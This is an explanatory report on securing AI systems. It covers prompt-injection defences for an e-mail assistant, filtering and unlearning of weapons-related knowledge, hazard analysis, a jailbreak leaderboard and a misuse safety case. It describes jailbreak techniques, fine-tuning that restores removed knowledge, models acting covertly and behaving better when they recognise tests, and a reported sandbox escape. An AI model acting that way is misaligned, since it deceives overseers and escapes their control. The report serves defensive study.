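Other systems are easier to add to an existing agent but can reduce its usefulness more. One of them, Progent, checks each use of a tool against a set of rules. Narisetty and colleagues found that, with a small, fairly weak model, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. They caution that they tried only one kind of adapted attack, and that researchers have tested most of these systems mainly against fixed lists of attacks.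 Filters and specially trained models also looked strong on such tests until attackers adapted.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) offers a proof instead of a test. It compares an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never follows hostile instructions. The real agent counts as secure if an attack reveals only what an outsider could also have learned from the imaginary one. For example, if an assistant is supposed to share its owner's free times with anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who tricks it into revealing those times has learned nothing extra.

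Dongol proves that an agent is secure in this sense if, before the agent first reads hostile text, the system permanently removes every tool that such text could make it misuse. The proof doesn't rely on the model resisting hostile instructions. It assumes that each hostile instruction triggers a single tool call, and that the model's decision about when to obey doesn't depend on secret information. It covers leaks but not other damage, such as deleted files, and it doesn't apply to agents that choose each step as they go. The restriction can also make an agent useless for some jobs, such as replying to email if it loses the ability to send mail as soon as it reads a message.

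### The retailer's assistant again

A less drastic rule would let the assistant reply. David C takes it from an online exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022. When a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. A stranger who e-mails the retailer cannot open personnel files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to open them while it handles his e-mail.

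To apply the rule, the retailer has to know who wrote the e-mail. The sender's address is poor evidence, because people can forge it. Until a customer logs in, the assistant should have only the powers of the general public, so it can explain the returns policy but not discuss anyone's order. Once she logs in, it can look up her own orders and start a return, because she could do both herself on the website.

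An e-mail may also contain text from several people, such as a forwarded message from a courier. The assistant should then be able to do only what every one of them is allowed to do. For the same reason, the retailer should start a fresh session for each customer. If one session handled all 2,000 of a day's e-mails, a hostile message from the morning could still influence replies in the afternoon.

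Refunds need a different arrangement because customers cannot approve their own. Under the rule, the model that reads the e-mail should not be able to issue refunds. It can record the order number and choose a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary software then issues the refund if the warehouse has scanned the returned coat, and sends other cases to a clerk. A customer may still return an empty box, but shops without AI face that fraud too.

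The clerk should read the customer's original e-mail as well as the model's summary, since hostile text can distort the summary. She should also approve a particular amount for a particular order. If an approval merely allows the agent to send its next message, as in one of Dongol's examples, a hostile instruction can use it to send a different message from the one the user read.

With these limits, a hostile e-mail can still make the assistant write a foolish reply to the sender, who may publish it and embarrass the retailer. It can also make the assistant start a return that the customer could have started herself. But the assistant cannot send her the customer list, as long as the login and the limits on its tools work properly. The limits make the retailer's service slightly less convenient. For example, a customer who wants her accountant to have an invoice may have to forward it herself.

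CaMeL can let an assistant do more than this rule allows, because its privileged model never reads the untrusted text and so can keep its powers. But it works best when a trusted person has asked for something specific, as the manager did. The retailer's assistant has no such request, since the customer's e-mail determines what needs doing. The retailer can prepare a branch for each common request and use the e-mail to choose between them, but then every branch must be safe for any sender to trigger, which in practice means applying the rule about powers again.

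A request such as "deal with my inbox" is much harder to secure, because nobody can list the necessary actions in advance and the agent has to decide what to do from the messages. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem in the field. OpenAI advises users to give agents specific instructions rather than ask them to review e-mail and take whatever action is needed. A user who ignores that advice is relying on the model to recognise every hostile message. For an inbox that contains contracts or medical records, it may be better to follow David C's advice and not use a language model.

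## Can a dangerous ability or a bad tendency be taken out of a model?

Limits on tools can protect the retailer's customer list, but they don't help when the model's answer is itself dangerous. A model can explain to a would-be terrorist how to make a virus spread more easily without using any tools. A developer can filter the answers, but people get around filters, and anyone with a copy of the model can run it without one. It would be safer if the model didn't have the dangerous knowledge at all.

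Developers have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data, making a finished model forget it, and training a model not to behave in certain ways. They may want to remove an ability (something the model can do, such as answering questions about virology) or a tendency (something it is inclined to do, such as insulting people). A model can keep an ability that it never shows, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that the ability has gone.

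### Leaving the material out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch to see what happens when material related to biological weapons is missing from the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 550 billion tokens of text. The models were weaker than other open models of that size.

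To build the filter, the researchers had a language model list the technical terms in 24,453 documents on relevant biology. The strictest version removed the 8% to 9% of training documents that contained at least two of these terms. In a milder version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

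The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology, not on whether they could help build a weapon. They found that a model could score 46% just by picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where the model never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of other subjects, common sense, and reading.

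In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous abilities, which their models were too small to show. They compared removing individual words and phrases from the training data with removing whole documents. Under the first method, an article about farming could lose a remark on food poisoning and keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the computing. The model trained without the individual words and phrases scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly below normal on biology, and about normal on other subjects.

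Like many inherently safer designs, filtering training data reduces the hazard but can't be proven to remove it. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on documents that were meant to be in English, but a few contained a phrase or two of French, and the model picked up some basic French. Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in labelling errors made their filter much less effective. They suspect that very large models might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that a filter misses.

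Filtering knowledge out of a model can also create a new hazard. The filtered models still answered medical questions, but often with nonsense that a patient might believe. One called bone cysts a type of bacteria. The developer therefore also has to train the model to decline such questions. When Rathi and Radford did this, the model whose training data had individual words filtered out refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model whose training data had whole documents filtered out refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

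### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who has a copy of a model can train it further, which researchers call fine-tuning. The retailer might fine-tune its assistant on old e-mails to teach it the house style. Someone with bad intentions might use fine-tuning to try to restore the knowledge that was removed.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models whose protections were added later. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone equipped to run 100 can easily run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get. The harmless documents and test questions they borrowed cost over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

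A later result is less reassuring. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. After further training on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, about the length of a short novel, the model predicted such articles as well as one trained on the unfiltered data.

The two results are not directly comparable. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specific questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted the next word of an article. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical writing long before it learns many facts. The models also differed in size, and medicine is a much broader subject than the biology of dangerous viruses. Still, 300 million tokens is so much more than 100,000 that the larger figure can't be assumed to hold for filtering in general.

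Glarou and Jaggi then combined filtering with training that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on those documents. The model then needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical text to catch up, which is 20 times as many as with filtering alone but only 0.01% of the text in its original training. With every method they tried, the model caught up within the amount of further training they tested, and they describe their goal as making the knowledge harder to acquire.

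Someone can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, without changing the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions whose answers appeared in the summaries of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary, so a filtered model with a search tool could presumably use what it found. The researchers reply that a person with the search tool could read the material themselves, so the model would add little. That is fair if the material is easy to follow, but less convincing if the person needs a model to explain ten difficult papers and work out how they fit together.

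### What unlearning leaves behind

Filtering has to happen before pre-training, so a developer who discovers a problem afterwards must either retrain the model or use a quicker method. "Machine unlearning" methods adjust a trained model to remove chosen knowledge. A widely used one, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal activity on text about the unwanted subject and is designed to leave its activity on other text unchanged. The model then does badly on questions about that subject.

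Knowledge removed by unlearning often comes back. Ziosi and colleagues report that unlearning suppresses harmful abilities in most situations, but people have restored them through hostile prompts and further training. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, an unlearning method called RMU made a model look much more ignorant of medicine than filtering medical words out of the training data did. But with further training, the filtered model needed 13 times as much text to catch up as the RMU model. A developer who tested both models only before further training would have chosen the one whose medical knowledge was easier to restore. When Rathi and Radford filtered whole documents instead, the filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model.

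Knowledge can even return by accident. O'Brien and colleagues studied models with circuit breaking, a protection that diverts a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. When they trained these models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons, the protection quickly stopped working. The filtered models' knowledge of biological weapons did not increase. So a retailer that trained a protected model on its e-mails might remove the protection without meaning to, and would have no reason to check.

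A quick recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge was there all along, because Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model also caught up quickly, although it had never seen the removed documents. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) offer better evidence that knowledge can remain after unlearning. They trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted information. This should be the ideal form of unlearning, since the model learns to answer as an ignorant one would, but a few steps of further training brought the unwanted ability back.

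Lee and colleagues also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate one that had gone through unlearning. The new model learned the wanted behaviour but did not learn the unwanted ability. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers while differing in what they have stored. This suggests a way to make unlearning last, although it requires training another model. Lee and colleagues propose a version that needs less computation because it starts from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model.

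A. Feder Cooper and colleagues argued in 2024 that deleting information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs are different goals. A model may still store a fact that it doesn't output, and it may still output a deleted fact if the remaining training data contain enough clues to infer it.

Suppression may be good enough when the developer keeps the model on its own computers, because customers can't then retrain it freely. The developer should still count it as a safeguard rather than removal, because the hazard is still present. Ziosi and colleagues worry that fragile measures will create unjustified confidence and lead companies to release models they would otherwise have held back.

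### Training against a tendency

Researchers faced a similar problem with gender bias before chatbots were common. Programs at the time often represented each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. Because the numbers were learned from ordinary writing, "nurse" ended up closer to "she" than to "he". Researchers corrected this by adjusting the vectors until "nurse" was about equally close to both.

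In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that the corrected vectors no longer showed the bias on the measurement researchers were using, but still contained much of it. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and other jobs that people associate with women. Any system built on the vectors could still pick up the stereotype from these associations.

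Training a language model against a bad tendency runs the same risk. In the best-known recent case, training by OpenAI and Apollo Research cut covert behaviour from over 10% to under 1%. The two organisations found that their models often recognised when they were being tested, and were less likely to act covertly when they did. The organisations could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

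In a made-up example, suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the tasks it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 8%. If training then raises its recognition of tests to 95% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls 16-fold, to 0.5%, while the model still acts covertly in 10% of real tasks.

There is no evidence that all of the real improvement came about this way, and a model that behaves well more often is worth having. But the low rate doesn't show that the tendency is gone. It is also unclear which documents a developer would leave out of the training data to prevent covert behaviour. Rathi and Radford suggest removing stories about AI systems that turn on people, or descriptions of how researchers test models. They think their results might extend to such cases, but they have not tried it.

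### Why toxicity differs from virology

Ziosi and colleagues see emerging evidence that models can robustly lack knowledge in complex fields such as science and engineering, but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity, meaning rude or hateful language. They cite O'Brien and colleagues and Lee and colleagues for the claim about knowledge.

One of their sources for the toxicity half is *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025). Li and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on a cleaned collection of web pages, and gave some of them extra text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. They asked each model to continue passages, many of them hostile to a group of people, and scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 100. They also tried several ways of making the models less toxic. "Steering" in the table means shifting a model's internal activity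 away from toxicity while it writes.

| | Clean data only | 10% of data from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41 | 50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32 | 29 |
| Training on preferred answers | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 |

The model trained on clean data still produced a fair amount of toxic text, although it had seen almost none in training. The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic at first but much easier to correct. Li and colleagues think this model had formed a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, so steering could reduce toxicity without disturbing much else. Strong steering still made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When 4chan data exceeded 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again.

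The other source is *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which rewrote some harmful text as well as filtering it. One of its rewriting instructions asks for a conversation in which a parent explains a sensitive subject to a child. According to O'Brien and colleagues, training on filtered data sometimes made models easier to trick with hostile prompts. They also retrained models from *Safety Pretraining*, and the filtered ones did not consistently resist the retraining better than unfiltered ones.

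O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what the behaviour requires. To explain how a particular virus became transmissible through the air, a model needs precise facts that appear in only a few documents, and it can't easily reconstruct them from other text if those documents are missing. To write an insult, it needs only ordinary words and the knowledge that people feel ashamed of being poor or fat.

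Teaching a model to refuse also works differently in the two cases. Rathi and Radford point out that a model with no medical training can learn to refuse medical questions by detecting unfamiliar words. Toxic remarks mostly consist of familiar words, so the model has to recognize how a speaker is using them. It gets better at this by training on examples, which filtering removes.

This explanation is plausible, but the words "complex" and "simple" don't capture it well. A rare fact can be simple, such as the name of one ingredient, and filtering may still remove it. The success of filtering seems to depend on whether the behaviour relies on information found in only a few places. If so, filtering will also work less well for knowledge that a capable model can derive from textbooks, and models will be able to derive more of it as they get better at reasoning.

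The evidence for the contrast is also weaker than it looks. In Li and colleagues' experiment, filtering alone reduced toxicity from 50 to 41. They tested whether a tendency is easier to control afterwards, not whether missing knowledge stays missing. The 2026 experiments on medicine support the claim that filtering can make a model ignorant, but Glarou and Jaggi's result casts doubt on whether it does so robustly. All these models were small, and nobody knows how well the findings apply to the largest ones.

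### When the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons

The biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used includes a question about which viruses are good at carrying genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Someone designing a weapon might want to know this, but so would a doctor developing a gene therapy, and there are far more such doctors than bioterrorists. Knowledge like this is called dual-use, and a filter that removes it for one group also removes it for the other.

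The losses also spread to neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, every method that made a model worse at medicine also made it somewhat worse at biology. A biology student who never asks about disease would therefore get slightly worse help. O'Brien and colleagues took an existing test as their target and did not try to settle which knowledge should be removed.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to people it has vetted. Filtering has most of its effect early in training, so the company could make the complete model by adding the missing material to the filtered one at a reasonable cost, without training from scratch. An outsider would still find this expensive. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping a single filtered model and giving trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. This would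 work because a filtered model can use facts it finds in its prompt, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering.

Both arrangements require the developer to keep control of the model or the database and to decide whom to trust. That decision is easy for a university hospital but harder for a talented student working alone. Both also leave the dangerous knowledge in one place, where a dishonest insider could misuse it. Misuse is somewhat easier to limit with the database, because its owner can log each search and withdraw access, whereas nobody can recall a stolen copy of a complete model.

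### What developers do now

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers do some basic filtering of training data for safety. Outsiders have little way to judge how well it works. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several companies mentioned such filtering, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent example, a new language model. Its developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training text, then trained the model further to follow safety principles. They list filters aimed at individual harms as future work.

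Developers have a commercial reason to be cautious about filtering, since the text they discard might have made the model better. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters meant to improve quality by removing poor text, and found that when data are scarce and computing is plentiful, "no filter can be the best filter". Removing a few documents on dangerous viruses discards less text, so developers will resist it less than a broad filter that discards 8% or 9% of all documents.

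Developers also have to decide whether to filter before they know what the model will be able to do. Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases that start from tests of a finished model, noting that these tend to leave out measures such as changes to pre-training. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights are only one part of the argument for its safety.

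Both teams that studied filtering recommend combining the methods. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to a filtered model, the model resisted answering questions about dangerous biology even when the prompt contained the answer, which filtering alone could not achieve. But none of the protections they tested held when they both retrained the model and put the answer in the prompt.

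## How are failure points found, and how is the remaining risk measured?

O'Brien and colleagues found the gap in their combined protections by retraining a model and putting the answer in its prompt at the same time. They could have missed it if they had tried each attack separately. Many failure points arise from combinations of parts that each pass their own test. People look for them by analysing a system's design, studying past incidents and deliberately attacking the system. Estimating the remaining risk is harder because the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any test.

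### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Rental cars once brought a ferry service in Washington State to a standstill. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device worked as designed, so it disabled cars parked on moving ferries. Drivers arriving in port couldn't start their cars, and the ferries had to wait for tow trucks.

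The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) tells this story to show what traditional hazard analysis can miss. The analyst divides a system into parts, estimates how often each part fails, and combines the results. This works for parts that fail randomly and independently, but it can miss accidents like those with the Therac-25, which can happen without any part failing.

Leveson and Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. A "controller" in STPA is a person, program or organisation that gives commands and receives feedback about the results. If the feedback is wrong, the controller may give a command that is disastrous at that moment. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose landing legs vibrated as they unfolded. The sensors registered the vibration as a touchdown, and the software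 switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, set out the method in four steps:

1. List the losses that matter to the people involved, the hazards that could lead to those losses, and the parts of the system that somebody can change.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up.
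3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, and write requirements that would prevent it.

They tried this on software that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. The steps carried over to AI, but their content changed. The losses included patients' privacy and artists' creativity as well as lives. The sepsis software's official role is to advise, but it is in effect in charge if a hospital requires its doctors to act on the warnings. An AI system's abilities can also change when developers retrain it or people find new uses for it, so safeguards that were once adequate may no longer be enough.

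Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every cause that older methods found, and more, at a lower cost. They invented the method, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive. The case studies show that analysts can apply STPA to AI, but not that doing so prevents accidents. A full analysis can take months, as in the insulin study, which involved monthly meetings with researchers for eight months, but a small company can do a rough version in an afternoon.

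### A short STPA pass on the e-mail assistant

In the retailer's safer arrangement for refunds, the assistant only records the order number and a reason. Ordinary software issues the refund once the warehouse has scanned the goods, and a clerk handles the other cases.

The losses that matter here are the retailer's money, the customer's money and the customer's trust. The hazard is a refund that is wrong or missing. The refund software and the clerk are both controllers, because either can give the command to pay. That command can be unsafe in several ways:

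| The command to pay | What happens | How it could come about | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given wrongly | A customer gets money for a coat she kept | Warehouse staff scan the label without opening the parcel | Open the parcel before scanning |
| Not given | A customer returns a coat and gets nothing | The assistant recorded the wrong order number, so the scan matches no request | Send every unmatched scan to a clerk |
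| Given too early | The clerk pays by hand, then the software pays again | The clerk's screen does not show refunds that are waiting for a scan | Keep one payment record that both must check |
| Stopped too soon | A customer returns two coats and gets money for one | The software closes the case after the first scan | Keep the case open until someone has accounted for every item |

None of these failures requires a hostile e-mail. Only one starts with a mistake by the model, so a better model would not prevent the other three.

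The diagram also shows a gap in the feedback. A customer whose refund never arrives will probably complain to the same inbox, which the same assistant reads. If the assistant records the wrong order number again, nobody at the retailer learns about the mistake. Complaints about refunds should therefore go straight to a clerk.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to an agent that manages a calendar. In the example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. No attacker is involved, and each tool works properly.

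The researchers start from the loss of privacy and derive a rule that software outside the model can enforce: an e-mail must not contain information that should be kept private from its recipient. They also require every change to an event to trigger an e-mail to each person attending, since colleagues who never hear about the change would miss the meeting. The software would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones without asking, and ask the user only about doubtful ones.

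They checked these rules on a simplified mathematical model of the agent, using a program that searched for any sequence of steps that would break them. The program quickly found leaks in the model without the rules, but none with them. That is a strong result for the simplified model, but they had not yet built the software for a real agent. The guarantee also depends on private information being labeled correctly. If the calendar service labels the medical appointment as public, the software will let it through.

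### What incident records add

Analysts can list only the failures they think of, but incident records can add others. Two American lawyers, for example, had to pay $5,000 after filing a document with six citations that an AI chatbot had invented, and a California law firm had to pay $31,000 for a similar mistake. The lawyers had failed to look up the cases, so the failure points also include a firm's procedure for checking documents, a deadline that leaves no time to check them, and a lawyer's belief that a chatbot works like a legal database. A court can address that belief directly, as one did when it made a Texas lawyer take a course on generative AI as well as pay a $2,000 penalty.

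A developer that tests only its model will find none of these points, and it may not know enough about legal work to look for them. Companies also tend to look for problems that their own staff know how to fix. If the retailer's programmers did the STPA alone, they might never learn that warehouse staff scan parcels without opening them when busy. The programmers should include the warehouse staff, the clerks and some customers.

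In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) describe the lawyers' cases as part of a much larger study. They collected 9,705 news articles from three databases of AI incidents and used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract what people had done in response. They found responses in 6,893 articles and sorted them into 32 types. Articles could have more than one label, for a total of 23,994 labels.

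The researchers started from an existing classification by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based on 13 published frameworks. About 40% of the labels did not fit it. They added categories for withdrawing a product or feature, legal action, financial remedies such as compensation, and denying responsibility. As an example of withdrawal, the study says Air Canada suspended its chatbot after the dispute with Jake Moffatt. The published frameworks had therefore omitted a good part of what organisations do after a failure, including ending the use of a system.

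The study counts what newspapers reported and, despite its title, does not measure which responses worked. A famous incident may produce dozens of articles, but near misses that nobody noticed don't appear at all. The researchers checked 300 of the model's classifications by hand, so some of the rest may be wrong.

News reports also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times people used the same systems without trouble. The retailer has far fewer complaints to study, but it knows how many e-mails the assistant handled. If it also checks a random sample of replies, it can estimate how many errors never led to a complaint.

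### Attacking four models in the same way

Companies also employ "red teams", people who try to make a system fail before an attacker does. Their results are often hard to compare, because each team tries different attacks. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, attempted a fairer comparison by testing four leading models with the same set of jailbreaks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

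The researchers collected 67 techniques, such as giving the model a persona or encoding part of a request, mostly from public sources. These can combine into more than 100 million attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester assembled another 500. The team tried them on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

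Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources. The team first tried each attack on eight requests from each subject, then tried the more successful ones on 24 others, and used all 72 requests only for the attacks that did well in both rounds. It counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
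|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,200, if one exists | over $14,200, if one exists |

The difference between models is far too large to be due to chance. Timm and colleagues attribute the stronger results to more than a year of work on several layers of safeguards, using methods that are already public. So the weaker results do not show that these attacks cannot be stopped.

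The cost estimates are rough. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of finding a universal Grok 4.5 jailbreak for cyberattacks at $24. A stricter estimate in the technical report, which allows for near-duplicate attacks and the cost of proving that an attack is reliable, is $206, though the models rank the same under both estimates. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and neither applies once someone has published a working attack for others to copy.

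"Universal" is also a demanding standard. An attack that worked on 70% of the requests about explosives would not count as universal, though it would be very useful to a bomber. The automatic grader also missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers confirmed. At that miss rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the cut-off.

The grader missed a third of successful biology attacks, so an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. It cannot be the full explanation, because the study recorded ten such jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues conclude that the errors hide some jailbreaks but do not change the comparison between models.

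### What a clean result proves

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each withstood all 1,000 random attacks. That doesn't mean the true rate of universal jailbreaks is zero. If the rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is

(1 − p)^n

If a model's failure rate is 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n random trials is about 5%. For example, if 0.3% of attacks work, there is about a 5% chance that none of 1,000 random attacks will work. So after n trials with no failures, statisticians take 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A higher rate is possible, but it would have made a result with no failures unlikely.

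For the two stronger models, the upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3% of attacks like those tested. The pool contains more than 100 million attacks, so if the sample was representative, the result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The minimum cost of $14,200 comes from the same kind of calculation.

The bound holds only for inputs like those in the test. The expert's attacks used the same techniques as the random ones, but 77% of them were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Anyone who saw only the random results would have badly underestimated a skilled attacker. The study also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which can be more powerful. More trials with the same 67 techniques would not show how the models handle a new one.

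The trials must also be independent. If the retailer tests its assistant on ten complaints, each reworded 100 times, it has 1,000 e-mails but little more than ten independent trials. The upper bound is then closer to 30% than to 0.3%.

### Small rates at a large scale

Suppose the retailer instead checks 1,000 randomly chosen e-mails and finds no wrongful refunds. The upper bound is again 0.3%, so at 2,000 e-mails a day, the assistant could still be paying up to six wrongful refunds daily. The retailer might accept that if refunds are small, and it can narrow the range by checking more e-mails.

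The remaining risk is much harder to measure for a popular chatbot. If people use a model a billion times a day and one use in a million causes harm, it causes harm 1,000 times a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need 3 million independent trials with no failures. To show that the model causes harm less than once a day, the developer would need 3 billion. Each answer would also need a grader that makes far fewer mistakes than FAR.AI's.

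Testing can measure common failures well, but it can't show that a very rare failure is rare enough for a product used on this scale. A developer who wants to claim that needs to rely on something else, such as a limit in ordinary software that makes the harm impossible, or several layers of protection.

### Layers that fail together

Suppose a model is protected by a filter on incoming requests, its own training to refuse, and a filter on its answers, and each layer misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. A developer could then measure each layer with a few hundred tests and claim a combined rate that would take thousands of tests to measure directly.

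But suppose that 5% of attacks use a disguise that defeats all three safeguards, such as a rare language that none of them handles well. Each safeguard could still miss only 10% of attacks in its own test, but together they would miss slightly more than 5%, about 50 times the 0.1% found by multiplying their miss rates. At Bhopal, bad management similarly disabled several protections at once.

Leveson and Thomas give an example from aviation. A manufacturer calculated that a type of aircraft battery would release gas once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The battery fault also cut power to the system for clearing smoke from the cabin, so it disabled the protection against its own effects.

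Timm and colleagues recommend separate layers to examine the request, the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and its answer. A monitor of the model's internal activity may catch a disguised request that gets past a filter on requests. But if a developer trains all its monitors on the same known attacks, they may all miss the same kinds of attack. The developer should test the layers together and record how often the second layer misses an attack that got past the first.

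A developer can also rely too much on a single layer, such as isolation. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a leading AI developer disclosed that an experimental model had combined several software weaknesses to escape its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in. If a sandbox is the only protection, nothing stops a model that gets out. Developers therefore need another layer, such as a separate monitor that raises an alarm and can shut the model down.

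Multiplying probabilities is just as dangerous when many agents run at once. If a developer tests 1,000 agents together and each independently has a 1% chance of trying to break out, the chance that 500 try is practically zero. But if the agents can exchange messages, one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others.

### From test results to expected harm

A red team can report that it took 40 hours to get past a model's safeguards, but that figure doesn't measure the expected harm. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to connect the two. They imagine a developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and ask how much the safeguards reduce that risk.

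The developer first has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. It then pays a red team to try to get the model to answer them, and records how many answers each member gets and how long it takes. In practice, the developer would also ban people who keep trying. Banning red team members would slow down the test, so the developer instead adds the time a banned person would need to get a new account to the recorded time.

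Experts must then estimate how many people attempt the harm each year (a), the damage from each success (D), how long people persist before giving up, and how the chance of success grows with time. The expected yearly damage is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) describes how many people persist for that long. The integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates R without the model and again with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

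Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Someone who spends ten weeks on an attempt, six of them getting past safeguards, makes as much progress as someone who spends four weeks with an unprotected model. In a made-up example, suppose that 20 people a year each spend ten weeks on an attempt, and that each success does 50 million euros of damage:

| | Chance of success | Expected damage a year | Added by the model |
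|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | €10 million | none |
| Unprotected model | 5% | €50 million | €40 million |
| Safeguarded model | 2% | €20 million | €10 million |

The safeguards remove three-quarters of the added risk. But if someone publishes an easy way around them, the six-week delay disappears and the added risk returns to 40 million euros a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release, and the developer to respond within a month if the risk estimate approaches its limit. When the safeguards suddenly collapsed in their simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because people needed time to complete their attempts. The developer could use that time to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

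The result is a safety case, which a developer could use when deciding whether to release a model. Its main advantage is that critics can see and change each assumption. For example, if better emergency planning would halve the damage from a success, it would also halve the risk calculated with the formula, without any change to the model.

Its main weakness is that the red team measures only one of the inputs. If 200 people a year attempted the harm instead of 20, every damage figure in the table would be ten times as high, and no test of the model would reveal it. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. Cautious guesses make the calculation safer to rely on, but if every guess is cautious, the developer may raise so many alarms that people stop listening. The method also suits only harms that take weeks of work. If a few answers were enough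 to cause a disaster within days, a response within a month would come too late.

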